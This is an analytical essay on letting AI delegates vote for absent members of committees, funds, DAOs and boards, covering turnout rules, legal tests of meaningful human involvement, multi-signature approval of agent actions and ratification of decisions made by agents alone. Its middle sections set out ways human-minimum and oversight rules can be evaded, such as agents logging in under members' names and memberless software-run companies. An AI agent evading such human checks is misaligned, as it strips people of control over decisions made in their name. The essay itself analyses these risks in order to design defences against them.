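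The proposal has several safeguards. Investors would first describe their views in both open-ended and multiple-choice answers, then update them before important meetings. Researchers would test the predictions against investors' actual votes. The system would notify each investor of its votes and the reasons for them as it cast them, and she could correct its profile of her.

These safeguards would help an investor who pays attention, but none of them requires her to do anything before her predicted vote counts. A notice sent after the vote can improve only the next prediction. According to the proposal itself, the models may also be less accurate for some groups than for others, and investors may disengage further. The proposal compares the danger of many systems voting alike with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading worsened a sudden fall in share prices.

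Its best reply is that fund investors have almost no influence to lose, so a prediction that is right most of the time could represent them better than a manager who never asked them. This is persuasive for investors who have told the system what they want, but the model would have little information about the rest. The 2 percent opt-in suggests that they could be the great majority.

The proposal is harder to defend where it suggests that a model might eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had far more time and knowledge. Researchers can check a prediction of her actual vote by asking her, but they can't observe how she would vote under those conditions. A fund could therefore defend almost any vote as the one its investors would have chosen on reflection. The proposal calls for research on letting investors review such predictions, which would at least give them a chance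 to object.

Predicted votes would change who decides how a fund votes its shares, but they would add little to a company's quorum because fund managers already vote those shares. Turnout would rise much more if people who own shares directly used the same technology.

### Simulations of delegates for absent voters

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulates AI delegates that learn from the past votes of the people they represent. The paper studies perpetual voting, in which the same people make a long series of decisions and the rules give more weight to those who have been losing. A group with 30 percent of the members can lose every ordinary majority vote, but under perpetual voting it should win about 30 percent of the time.

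These rules depend on a record for each voter, and absences distort it. Under a rule called Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each round. The voters who approved the winning option then lose a combined weight equal to the total number of voters, which keeps the average weight at 1. Someone who stays away never approves a winner, so she never loses weight. If she misses the first ten rounds, she returns with a weight of 11, eleven times the average.

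Shah and colleagues ran each simulation for 50 rounds, with 20 voters choosing among five options, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Fourteen voters belonged to a majority group and six to a minority. Each option had five features, such as its cost or feasibility, and each voter approved the options that scored high enough on the features she cared about. They compared full turnout, partial turnout without delegates, and partial turnout with a delegate for each absent voter. Each delegate estimated its voter's priorities from the rounds in which she had voted.

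Absences generally made the perpetual rules less fair. Voters went longer without a result they liked, and under two of the three rules influence became more unequal. Delegates brought both measures nearly back to their full-turnout levels. They did slightly worse on a third measure, which checks whether voters win about as often as their numbers justify. The benefits lasted until voters missed more than half the rounds, which left the delegates too few real votes to learn from.

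In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe the work by Shah and colleagues as a study of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. Shah and colleagues mention participatory budgeting only as an example of where absences occur, and their study had no residents, budget or language models. Han and colleagues also write that the delegates' results matched those under full turnout. Shah and colleagues used a looser test, which counted a result as a match if it agreed with either full turnout or partial turnout without delegates, so a delegate could pass by reproducing the partial-turnout outcome it was supposed to correct.

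The simulation also favors the delegates because its voters chose by adding up weighted features, just as the delegates assumed. The voters' preferences never changed, and they never talked to one another. Real members may vote against a project they would normally like because they distrust the contractor, which no list of features would reveal.

Still, the finding about absences suggests setting a minimum level of human participation for each member instead of each vote. A delegate that learns from its principal's votes can keep representing her only if she keeps voting. An organisation could suspend a delegate whose principal has not voted herself for some time, but it shouldn't copy the 50 percent figure, which comes from artificial voters.

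### Votes by token

Trent McConaghy suggested AI delegates for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members usually have one vote per blockchain token.

The blockchain checks only that the voter has the account's private key. A holder can use the key herself or give it to a program, and the record looks the same either way. She can also spread her tokens over many accounts. Votes from 500 accounts might come from 500 people, or from one person running one program. A DAO that wants a minimum level of human participation needs proof from outside the blockchain that its voters are people.

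Suppose a DAO has a million tokens and a quorum of 200,000. People vote with 50,000 tokens and AI delegates vote with 180,000. The vote is valid, and the delegates cast 78 percent of the votes. Even without AI, meeting this quorum doesn't show that many people took part, because one holder with 200,000 tokens could meet it alone.

Many DAOs let holders assign their tokens to a shared representative. If that representative uses AI, one system may vote for thousands of people who have given it no individual instructions, much as a fund manager does. Shah and colleagues deliberately avoided this by giving every absent voter a separate delegate that could not pass votes on. When delegates can pass votes on, someone may assign her vote to a friend who then assigns both their votes to a stranger.

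Participants in token networks have suggested that delegates who use AI should stand aside when a vote affects their own role. This is sensible, but it can prevent a valid vote where there is a turnout quorum. If the DAO in the example votes on limiting AI delegates and they all stand aside, only 50,000 tokens remain, so the vote falls short of the quorum and the delegates keep their powers. Tokens whose delegates stand aside should therefore count toward the quorum but not as votes, as broker non-votes do, or the voting power should return to their owners for that vote. The DAO would also need to know when delegates have passed votes on to others, since a delegate could otherwise stand aside and let a second one vote in its place.

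### A turnout floor, fresh confirmation or expiry

An organisation that accepts AI delegates in a mass vote could require a minimum number of votes from people, ask members to confirm their delegates' votes on major matters, or make delegates' authority expire. The cooperative's merger would fare differently under each rule:

| Rule | Example | Result for the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout floor | At least 500 votes must come from people | 600 is enough; passes 1,680 to 820 |
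| Fresh confirmation | A delegate's vote counts only if its principal confirms it after seeing the final terms | If a quarter confirm, 1,075 votes; no quorum |
| Expiry | Authority lapses after a year unless the member renews it | If 60 percent have renewed, 1,740 votes; no quorum |

A turnout floor is the simplest rule to explain, but it lets the merger pass even though the people who voted opposed it by 420 to 180. Opponents could also block the merger by boycotting the vote. If 101 of the 420 stay at home, only 499 people vote, too few to meet the floor. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes from people avoids this, as it does on a small committee. With a minimum of 250, the merger would fail whether or not the opponents voted, because only 180 people supported it.

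Fresh confirmation addresses the problem most directly, because a vote counts only if a person has at least seen the question. Some would click "confirm" without reading, but people also fill in ordinary ballots that way. Turnout is the harder problem, because the cooperative would need 1,400 of the 1,900 principals to respond to reach 2,000 votes. Only about a quarter of ExxonMobil's individual investors regularly vote, and the figure in the table assumes a similar response. The cooperative could set a lower quorum of 1,000 for votes that people have cast or confirmed. It should require confirmation only for mergers, rule changes and similar decisions, since members who get requests every week will soon stop reading them. ExxonMobil similarly lets investors leave certain transactions out of a standing instruction.

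Expiry requires the least effort from members. It removes delegates whose principals have forgotten them, whereas an annual reminder does nothing if nobody opens it. Delaware's default limit of three years on a stockholder's proxy is a reasonable maximum, but an AI delegate probably needs a shorter one because the supplier may replace the underlying model before then. However, renewing a delegate does not show that a member considered a particular motion, since all 1,900 members could have renewed theirs the week before the merger was announced.

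For the cooperative, the best combination is probably annual expiry for every delegate, fresh confirmation by members on major matters, and a modest minimum of human yes votes on everything else. It should publish separate totals for votes that members cast themselves, votes they confirmed and votes their delegates cast alone. Members could then see whether 2,500 people or only 600 took part in a vote with 25 percent turnout.

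## How human minimums are evaded and what makes evasion harder

Publishing separate totals for human and AI votes helps only if the votes in the human column came from people who were paying attention. Any human minimum has the same weakness. To evade one is to meet its letter without the participation it exists to secure. Suppose the nine-member committee requires three people to attend. Its members could get around this in several ways:

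| Target of the evasion | What the members do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An absent member's AI agent logs in under her name, and the chair counts her as attending | Legislators who vote for absent colleagues |
| Duration | Three people answer the roll call, then two leave | Bylaws under which a quorum lasts until the meeting ends |
| Substance | Three people stay and approve whatever the delegates propose | Directors who sign what others give them |
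| Structure | The committee hands the decision to a subcommittee that has no human quorum | Companies designed to run without human members |

Impersonating a member breaks the rules almost everywhere. The rest can be entirely legal, so a body can't rely on punishing offenders.

### Voting for absent colleagues

On February 7, 2025, the US House recorded Representative Byron Donalds of Florida as casting two votes on an energy bill. The House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) alleged in a letter to the Speaker that Donalds was in Los Angeles that day to tape a television show, and that a colleague, Kat Cammack, had used his voting card. They are his political opponents, and the House does not appear to have ruled on the allegation. Donalds did not deny it when reporters asked him, according to Punchbowl News' *Donalds brushes off ghost voting allegations*.

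The House has banned members from voting for absent colleagues since 1981, a few years after it introduced electronic voting, and it reprimanded a member for this in 1987. In the 2025 case, someone used a Republican's card to vote for a Democratic motion, which looked odd. The letter suggests that the case came to light only because of this mistake.

Italians called members of parliament *pianisti*, or pianists, if they leaned across to press absent neighbours' voting buttons. The NZ Herald reports that this let the absent members claim a daily attendance allowance of €250. Television cameras often caught the pianists, but no vote ever went to a recount. In 2009 the lower house started asking members to press a finger on an electronic reader as they voted. Enrolment was voluntary, and 19 of the 630 members refused, including Paolo Guzzanti, who thought the solution was worse than the problem.

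The system cost €450,000, or about €700 per seat. Three days after it started, two deputies still voted for absent neighbours, according to Blitz Quotidiano, and the Speaker threatened repeat offenders with suspension. Bulgaria's parliament also turned to fingerprints to stop members from using each other's cards, after long delays in collecting the data (Biometric Update's *Bulgarian parliament moves to fingerprint voting system*).

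AI agents make this kind of fraud easier because it no longer requires a colleague in the next seat. A member can give an agent her password, and the voting system will record the agent's votes as hers. The agent is also less likely than a distracted colleague to cast the wrong vote.

For online meetings, the nearest equivalent to Italy's reader is a phone or security key that requires the member's fingerprint or PIN at each vote. This stops an agent that has only her password, but it doesn't show that she heard the debate. She could be in a taxi, tapping her phone whenever the agent prompts her. The chair can catch some of these cases by asking an unannounced question about what the last speaker said.

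These checks cost money and, as Guzzanti complained, take away some of members' privacy. They can also be unfair, since a member who speaks through a text-to-speech device might fail a test designed to catch synthetic voices. An occasional question from the chair is probably enough for a committee of nine people who know one another, but a cooperative with 10,000 members would need the verification device.

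### Quorums that outlast the people in them

Checking attendance at the start of a meeting achieves little if everyone can then leave. Arizona's *Quorum and voting* statute (section 10-3824) allows a corporation's articles or bylaws to treat a quorum present at the start of a board meeting as lasting until adjournment, even if directors leave.

On a nine-seat board with a quorum of five, five directors could open the meeting and four could then leave. A majority of the directors present can ordinarily act for the board, so the one who stayed could apparently decide everything alone. Farley tried something similar as the last director of Applied Energetics, but the Delaware courts stopped him.

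The Texas Business Organizations Code has a similar rule for shareholders of real estate investment trusts, which own property on behalf of investors. Under that rule, the quorum lasts unless the trust opts out.

Rules that let a quorum last after people leave are meant to stop the losing side from breaking it by walking out. Counting people before every vote prevents a meeting from continuing with too few of them, but it makes walkouts effective again. As a compromise, a body could let the quorum last only for the motion under debate when someone leaves. If a committee has only the three people it needs and one walks out during the debate on the office lease, it can still vote on the lease, but it can't then approve the budget with two people and four AI delegates.

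Arizona also lets bylaws authorise directors to vote by proxy, and its rules on those proxies do not specify who may hold one. If a board adopted both options, its directors could sign proxies, attend for the first minute and leave. It is unclear whether they would still be among "the directors present" when the board voted.

The Arizona rules include two safeguards that would suit AI delegates. A proxy expires after one month unless the form sets a different period, and a director who appoints a proxyholder remains legally liable.

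### People who sign what they are given

A person can attend an entire meeting and contribute nothing. This has long been a problem in company law with nominee directors, who lend their names to companies that other people run. Some do real work, but others sign whatever they receive.

Many British nominee directors came from Sark, an island in the English Channel. In 1999 the British government went to court to disqualify one islander, Philip Croshaw, who was signing company documents thousands of times. The judge said that courts would not tolerate someone who took on so many directorships and then "totally abrogates responsibility". The trade department announced a "fatal blow" to the practice, but *'Fatal Blow' Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), found that the nominees moved to places such as Cyprus,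 Dubai and Mauritius. ICIJ's *Meet the Queen of Nevis* reports that one woman who moved to the Caribbean island of Nevis was officially a director of more than 1,200 companies.

One of the nominees, Jesse Hester, told ICIJ through his lawyer that he was a genuine director because he had the right to refuse to sign documents and was free to resign. A member who approves everything an AI delegate proposes could make the same defence. She would be right that she has these powers, but that doesn't show whether she ever uses them.

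British regulators have recently banned directors for failing to use their powers. The Insolvency Service's *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies* describes Neville Taylor, whom a firm called Atherton paid £266,914 to take over struggling companies. A 40-hour week split equally among 400 companies would have given him six minutes for each. He made little or no attempt to check the records or assets of 12 of the companies, and more than £7.6 million could not be traced.

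A milder case from May 2026 is more relevant to a human minimum. Suzanne Harley-Davies was a director of two companies that supported the Atherton scheme. She had no part in running the scheme, but she made only "limited enquiries" into what the companies were doing. She received a four-year ban, according to the Insolvency Service's *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties at companies*.

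Both bans came after the damage, and a chess club has no regulator to impose one. Arizona law has an easier way to make passive people answerable. A director who is present when the board acts counts as having agreed, unless she objected to the meeting at the start or had her dissent or abstention recorded. She has until 5 p.m. on the next business day to send the corporation written notice of her dissent or abstention.

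Habit is more likely to weaken a human minimum than hired nominees are, because few committees would hire people to make up a human quorum. Three conscientious members who have watched the AI delegates get thirty routine motions right will probably read the next one less carefully.

### Data protection law on token approval

The closest legal test for this kind of approval is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to.

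The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered an attempt to avoid being covered by the article in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. But the German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to people whose credit scores were too low.

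The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could get around the article by splitting the work between them. The woman would also have struggled to get an explanation, because the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to give one and the bank generally would not know how the score worked. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court describes the test as whether clients give the score "a determining role".

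By analogy, an AI delegate's recommendations are the real decisions if the people at the meeting almost always adopt them. But the ruling does not establish how much thought those people would have to give a recommendation for the decision to count as theirs, because the court found that the decision was made at SCHUFA, before anyone at the bank was involved.

Under the general rules in Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

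The act has an easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Hester's defence would satisfy that test, since he could always have refused to sign, but it would probably fail the general one.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, requires a person's involvement in a decision to be active. The ICO says the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Under the regulator's updated draft guidance, the person must also understand the basis of the automated output, the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. The consultation on that draft closed on May 29, 2026, according to Burges Salmon, another law firm. The ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations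 have applied the requirement inconsistently.

These laws protect individuals whose personal data is used in a decision. They could apply when a housing cooperative uses AI to reject an applicant, but not when a committee rents an office. For most motions, the laws can serve only as a model.

### Forty motions in two minutes

Suppose a committee's rules require one person to approve everything its AI delegates agree on. The delegates debate overnight and produce 40 motions. In the morning, a member approves them all in two minutes, or three seconds each.

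She could have rejected any of the motions, so she passes the test for the intelligence services. If she had never seen them before, she would almost certainly fail the test of meaningful involvement, because nobody can read and weigh a contract in three seconds. Her perfect record of agreement also resembles that of the banks that followed SCHUFA's scores.

Two minutes is plenty of time for a human member to vote on 40 motions if she read them all the evening before and settled her doubts by email. Voting quickly and agreeing to every motion are both evidence of a rubber stamp, but they don't prove one, since she may have prepared well and the AI delegates may have drafted 40 good motions. A better check is to pick three motions at random and ask her what each one does and what would have made her refuse it.

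Requiring a written reason for each approval is a weaker safeguard now that a language model can write 40 reasons in seconds. Making them up used to be nearly as much work as reading 40 motions. Spoken answers to the chair's questions are harder to fake, but at three minutes per motion, 40 motions would take two hours.

The committee could instead limit the number of motions. With a cap of ten per session, the 40 motions would take four sessions. The delegates could get around the cap by combining motions into a few enormous ones, so the committee would also need to limit each motion to one subject. It would need an exception for emergencies too. Because the cap would delay a lot of harmless business, the committee would do better to apply the cap and the questioning only to expensive or disputed motions. It could approve the routine ones in a single batch and record them that way in the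 minutes.

### What a signature can prove

Software can enforce some of these checks. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way for several people to approve an AI agent's action before it goes ahead. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the IETF, which has not endorsed it. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the system.

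The idea comes from the two-person rule for nuclear weapons and large treasury payments, under which nobody can act alone. It works like this:

1. The organisation lists who may approve the action and in what role, how many of them must do so, and how far apart their signatures may be. The default limit is 15 minutes.
2. Each approver gets a one-time request containing a hash of the exact action, a short code that changes if the action changes. She signs on her own device, which first verifies that she is its user.
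3. The software rejects signatures for a different action, from anyone not on the list, or from someone who has already signed. It also rejects a second signature from the same device key under another name.
4. The software that will carry out the action repeats all the checks, and a single failure blocks it.

Tying each signature to a hash of the text would prevent delegates from accepting amendments their principals never saw. Suppose three members have signed for a one-year, $40,000 office lease, and a delegate then agrees to extend it to five years. The hash no longer matches, so the three signatures become invalid and the members have to sign again. They would also have to sign again if someone corrected a typing error in the approved text.

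The September 2026 version fixes a flaw in the earlier ones, which claimed to prove the order in which people had signed. The order matters if, for example, an inspector is supposed to sign only after the responsible official. In the earlier versions, someone could prepare all the requests in advance, collect the signatures in reverse and present them in the right order. In the new version, each person can sign a hash of the previous person's completed approval, although this doesn't prove that the signer looked at that approval.

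Schrock acknowledges that signatures also don't show that people understood what they signed, or that they acted freely and without colluding. Three signatures may not even come from three people, because one person might have enrolled under three identities with three devices. Whoever controls the screens could also show each approver a different description of the action. More signatures can make matters worse if everyone assumes that someone else has checked, so the draft restricts the procedure to rare actions with serious consequences.

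The draft also recommends recording when each approver received, opened and signed a request. The system has no batch signature, so the member with 40 motions would leave 40 signatures about three seconds apart. The committee could then disregard approvals that came too quickly. This might catch her once, but next time she could open all the requests and sign them after a break. The system's operator also supplies the times, and Schrock advises treating them sceptically unless the operator has signed them too.

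### Moving the decision elsewhere

These checks don't help if the decision never reaches the people they apply to. If the human quorum covers only the full committee, the committee could send all leases to a subcommittee with three seats and a quorum of two. Two AI delegates could then commit the full committee to the $40,000. This could happen without anyone intending it, because committees often create subcommittees to save work. The National Labor Relations Board likewise arranged for some of its powers to pass to other officials whenever it lost its quorum.

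A rule that three people must attend each meeting has no effect if a company acts by written consent and never meets. Delaware boards can act this way only if every director agrees, so all of them must at least sign. Limited liability companies often have more freedom. The law professor Shawn Bayern cites a model statute that lets members take any action without a meeting.

The remedy is to apply the human minimum to the decision itself. For example, the committee could rule that a contract above $25,000 is valid only if three members have voted on it themselves, wherever the vote takes place. The drawback is that a subcommittee can no longer spare the other members that work. California takes a less strict approach, making it harder to create a board committee than to pass an ordinary motion.

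Some structures remove people from the organisation entirely. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American law already allows this. A founder sets up a limited liability company with herself as its only member. The company adopts an operating agreement under which it does whatever a piece of software decides. She transfers the software's equipment and any necessary intellectual property to the company. She then withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

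Matt Scherer thinks courts would not let the company continue after its last member left. He points out that New York defines such a company as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the statute's working rules, which allow for periods without members. Bayern's argument about definitions is more convincing than Scherer's. But under New York's working rules, a company without members dissolves by default, and an exception for a temporary gap is weak support for a permanent one. Bayern's stronger point is that only one state has to accept the idea, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed. This approach relies on finding a more accommodating jurisdiction, as the Sark nominees did.

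Bayern has other designs in case courts insist on members. Two companies can become each other's only member after the founder leaves both. A founder can also pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and require 990 of them to attend and agree before anyone changes what the software does. If she pays 20 of them to promise to vote no, at most 980 can agree, short of the 990 needed. Requiring a single human member would not achieve much either, because one cooperative person is enough to put software in charge, according to a short version of the argument published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019).

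Bayern's 1,000-member company has a very high human minimum, but that minimum makes it harder for the members to stop the software. If too few people attend a meeting, the software carries on as before, whereas the nine-member committee can't act without enough people present. A body that gives AI delegates standing authority should therefore require many people to extend that authority and very few to suspend it, and the authority should expire if nobody renews it. Because one or two members could suspend the delegates just to be obstructive, a suspension should last only until the next meeting with a human quorum.

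To spot arrangements like these, a body needs to know who is behind each delegate. A register could list each delegate's principal, supplier and underlying model, along with the person who configures the delegate. It might reveal that one consultant runs five supposedly separate delegates, or that a delegate's principal is a company controlled by software.

Some members will object that this invades their privacy. Nominee directors also said they were protecting their clients' privacy, and a few of those clients may have had good reasons to want it. Letting only the chair and an auditor see the register would address most of that concern. False entries are harder to deal with. Bayern notes that a company's promoter could invent a member, and operating agreements are usually private. The chair could phone a few of the listed principals each year, without warning, and suspend any delegate whose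 principal can't be reached or doesn't know what the delegate has been voting for.

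## What follows when only AI agents attend

In an all-agent session, which can be a whole meeting or part of one, no person attends. This means there is no chair to phone a delegate's principal if the delegate seems untrustworthy. The agents may also keep debating and voting after the body has lost its quorum, and with it the power to act, because nobody is there to point this out.

### Planned, accidental and deliberate sessions

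A committee can schedule an all-agent session to prepare for a decision. The members' delegates compare positions and draft a motion overnight, much as agents do on Habermolt, and the members decide the next day. The session needs no quorum because it has no power to decide. The committee should treat any deals the delegates strike as proposals, since no principal has agreed to them.

An accidental session happens when every member sends a delegate and assumes somebody else will attend, or when the last person leaves or loses connection. If seven members each send a delegate to 80 percent of meetings, and choose independently, about one meeting in five will have no people.

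In a deliberate session, the members intend the agents to decide without them. A limited liability company might be able to allow this in its operating agreement, but in a body with a human minimum, it is the most complete way to evade that minimum. The log of a deliberate session can look the same as the log of an accidental one, so the body may have to ask its members what they had arranged.

Nobody seems to have documented a board or committee decision made with only AI agents present. The closest press reports are about note-taking software. *AI note takers standing in for online meeting attendees* (disassociated, 2025) quotes Lisa Bonos and Danielle Abril of the Washington Post, who described a Zoom call with six people and ten AI note-takers. *AI note-takers are flooding virtual meetings* (Frauenfelder, 2025) describes a Post reporter who logged in for an interview, found only a bot,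 and left after nine minutes.

Both calls had at least one person on them, and note-takers do not vote. But George Washington University's *AI Bots Are Replacing Humans in Meetings* (2025) notes that people already send some of these assistants in their place, so a session attended only by AI agents could happen by accident with existing technology.

### What a meeting without a quorum may do

Robert's Rules let a meeting without a quorum only set a time to continue, take a recess, adjourn, or try to obtain a quorum. Another manual, the American Institute of Parliamentarians' Standard Code, allows no votes, even on adjourning. It lets the chair open the meeting to show that the organisation held it, hear reports, and then announce that it is over.

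The American Institute of Parliamentarians' *Actions Without a Quorum Under AIPSC* (2020) applies Robert's Rules and the Standard Code to an annual meeting during the COVID-19 pandemic. The quorum was 25, but only the president and secretary came, and they agreed to continue the meeting six months later. Robert's Rules would have allowed this, but the Standard Code did not.

The opinion defends the stricter rule by arguing that Robert's Rules do not require those present to tell absent members the new date. A faction could tell just enough allies to make a quorum and take over the organisation. Four AI delegates could do the same for their principals by continuing a meeting at three in the morning. Robert's Rules also give these powers to members, and delegates are not members. It would be safer for the software to pause an all-agent session and for a person to set the new date and notify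 everyone.

Kazakh law gives a depleted board a similarly narrow power. If a company's board has too few members left for a quorum, those who remain may call a shareholders' meeting to elect more.

### Whether the decision has any effect

Suppose the nine-member committee's delegates approve the $40,000 office lease in an all-agent session. The law could treat the result in four ways:

- No meeting took place, so the votes are only text in a log. Early editions of the manual behind the Standard Code took this view of inquorate gatherings: "Until a quorum is present there can be no meeting."
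- The decision is void, meaning that it never had legal effect.
- The decision is voidable, meaning that it takes effect unless someone with the right to object has it set aside.
- The decision was defective, but the body must honour it because an outsider relied on it.

On a Delaware board, the agents' approval would have no effect by itself. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery clarifies scope of the court's power to validate* (2020) explains that such a board can act only by a resolution at a meeting or by the written consent of every director. George Farley, the only director left on a three-seat board, could do neither alone. The case for treating a decision as valid is even weaker when no directors attend the meeting.

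Article 58 of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* requires a board quorum of at least half of the directors. It allows a director who did not take part in a decision, or who voted against it, to challenge it in court if the board broke the law's procedures or the company's charter. A shareholder may challenge the decision only if it also violates the rights and legitimate interests of the company or the shareholder. The article gives no such right to suppliers or lenders.

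If all nine directors of a Kazakh company sent AI delegates and every delegate voted yes, these rules might still let all nine directors sue over the decision. They could sue if the delegates' attendance did not count, because no director would have taken part. If a court instead treated each delegate's vote as the director's own, none of them could sue under the article. A director who later regretted the decision would have to argue that her own delegate did not represent her. She would probably succeed, because Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions, and she could wait to see how the deal turned out before suing.

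The risk of challenge that Ospanov sees in SKAI's case would be much greater in an all-agent session, which would have no human votes to rely on. SKAI's board usually has enough human votes without counting SKAI's.

### Outsiders who relied on the decision

The landlord may know nothing about this. Suppose the committee is the board of a British company, and its office manager signs the lease the morning after the session. Section 40 of the Companies Act, *Power of directors to bind the company*, protects people who deal with a company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind it as free of any limits in its constitution. The landlord does not have to ask about those limits, and the law presumes that he acted in good faith. Even knowing that the directors were exceeding their powers would not by itself prove bad faith.

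It is less clear that a quorum is one of these "limits". The leading case, *Smith v Henniker-Major* (2002), concerned an earlier version of the section. A company had a possible claim against its solicitors. One director, Smith, held a board meeting by himself, although the quorum was two, and transferred the claim to himself. Walters (2002), in *Section 35A and quorum requirements*, counts four judgments with four different readings of the law:

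- The trial judge, Rimer, held that a quorum is a condition the board must meet before it has any power. On this reading the section does not protect anyone who deals with an inquorate board.
- Two appeal judges ruled, for different reasons, that Smith could not use the section to cure his own failure to follow the company's rules. They left open whether a genuine outsider could.
- The third appeal judge, Robert Walker, would have applied the section to any genuine decision by people with substantial grounds for claiming to be the board.

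Walker distinguished procedural irregularities from "a nullity or non-event". According to Humphreys' *No validation of director's act*, Walker thought even Smith's one-man meeting would have been enough to protect an outsider who believed it was proper. Walters preferred Rimer's reading because it was at least certain, although it makes outsiders check whom they are dealing with.

An all-agent session does not fit well even within Walker's test, because no person made a decision. The current section refers to the power of "the directors", while the old one referred to "the board of directors". This change may help the landlord a little, but he would do better to argue that the company let the office manager appear to have authority to sign.

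If the lease does bind the company, the directors are still liable for exceeding their powers. A shareholder can ask a court to stop an act beyond those powers, but not one the company is already legally obliged to carry out. The committee therefore has much better options before anyone signs the lease than after.

### Ratification

Ratifying a defective decision means adopting it later through a valid one. Clubs that follow Robert's Rules can do this by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum. Dummies gives the example of a few members who hire a roofer for emergency repairs when they have no quorum. If the club refuses to ratify the contract, those members must pay the bill themselves. An AI delegate cannot pay a roofer, so the roofer would have to seek payment from whoever let it place the order.

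Skadden's *Sections 204 and 205 of Delaware Corporation Law* (2017) explains that Delaware courts used to refuse to retroactively validate corporate acts that were void or voidable because the company had broken technical procedural rules. Sections 204 and 205, in force since 2014, now allow such validation. As first enacted, they did not cover nonstock corporations, according to *Restoring Equity* (2020), so a nonprofit would need to check whether they apply to it.

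Suppose the committee is a Delaware board and an officer has signed the lease on the strength of the agents' vote. Under section 204, the Delaware Code's *Ratification of defective corporate acts and stock* (2024), the directors would proceed as follows:

1. They adopt a resolution that identifies the lease and its date, states what was wrong with the authorisation, and approves the ratification. Here the resolution would have to disclose that no director attended.
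2. They meet the quorum and voting requirements that apply to such a lease now, or those that applied at the time if they were higher. If the bylaws required five directors on the night of the session, the board cannot lower the figure to three and ratify with three.
3. They put the matter to the stockholders, with at least 20 days' notice, if the original act needed stockholder approval. A one-year office lease normally would not.
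4. They file a certificate with the state if the original act required a filing. Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024) notes that this certificate need not describe the act or what went wrong.
5. They notify the stockholders, including those who held shares at the time of the session. This notice does have to give the details, and it starts a period of 120 days for challenges.

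The lease then counts as valid from the day the officer signed it. If nobody has signed anything, there is little to ratify, and the directors can vote on the lease as a new proposal.

Under Section 205, according to FindLaw, the company, its directors and its stockholders may ask the Court of Chancery to validate a defective act or declare a ratification ineffective. The court may consider whether the people who approved the act believed they were following the rules, who has relied on it, and who would be harmed if it were or weren't validated. Members who each thought a colleague was attending would have a better case for validation than members who had agreed to stay away.

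The court's power to validate is broad. Laster (2020), in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, ruled that the court could validate even Farley's grants of shares and salary to himself, because the company had the power to issue shares and pay its officers and lacked only proper authorisation. Laster did not decide that the court should validate them. By the same reasoning, a court could consider validating a lease that only AI agents had approved.

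The directors who ratify the lease should decide the matter afresh, asking whether they would take this lease today, at this rent. No person weighed the lease when the agents approved it. If the directors ask only whether the agents followed their instructions, the company will have a backdated decision that no person made. The directors should also discuss the lease together, since signing the minutes afterwards did not make up for a director's absence in *Lippman*.

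An honest vote may go against the lease, and by then the landlord may have turned away other tenants. That risk is a reason to hold the vote quickly, but it also means the directors choose less freely than they would have at a proper meeting.

### Nearly 600 decisions without a quorum

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010) shows how much there can be to repair after a body acts with too few members. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007 it had four, two of whom were about to leave. The four delegated all the board's powers to a group of three, including one of the departing members. The law set a quorum of two for such a group.

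The delegation took effect on December 28, and Kirsanow's appointment expired on December 31. For the next 27 months the other two, Wilma Liebman and Peter Schaumber, decided cases as a quorum of a group that no longer had a third member. They relied on a Justice Department opinion that this was lawful.

The court ruled 5 to 4 that it was not, because the group had to keep three members for the delegation to remain valid. On the government's reading, the board could have satisfied the law by including a third member for one minute before her term ended. The majority compared the arrangement to a tail that would "continue to wag after the dog died". A committee does something very similar when its members answer the roll call, hand over to their AI delegates and leave.

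Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, argued that the law's wording allowed two members of a properly formed group to act, whatever the reason for the third's absence. He also doubted that Congress wanted the board to stop work for so long. His reading is respectable, but Congress had raised the board's quorum from two to three in 1947, and the delegation made that change meaningless.

The NLRB's *Two-Member Cases* lists 595 affected decisions. LaborUnionReport's *NLRB outlines plans for considering 2-member cases* (2010) reports that 96 were on appeal when the court ruled, and that the board asked for all 96 back. The board gave each returned case to a three-member panel that included Liebman and Schaumber. In August, Cary's *NLRB Issues First Decisions in Remanded Cases* (2010) reported that the panels had upheld the first four decisions without dissent.

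Schaumber's term ended later the same month. Bricker's *New complication to resolving two member NLRB decisions* (2010) points out that two newer members then had to review each remaining case and could reverse the result.

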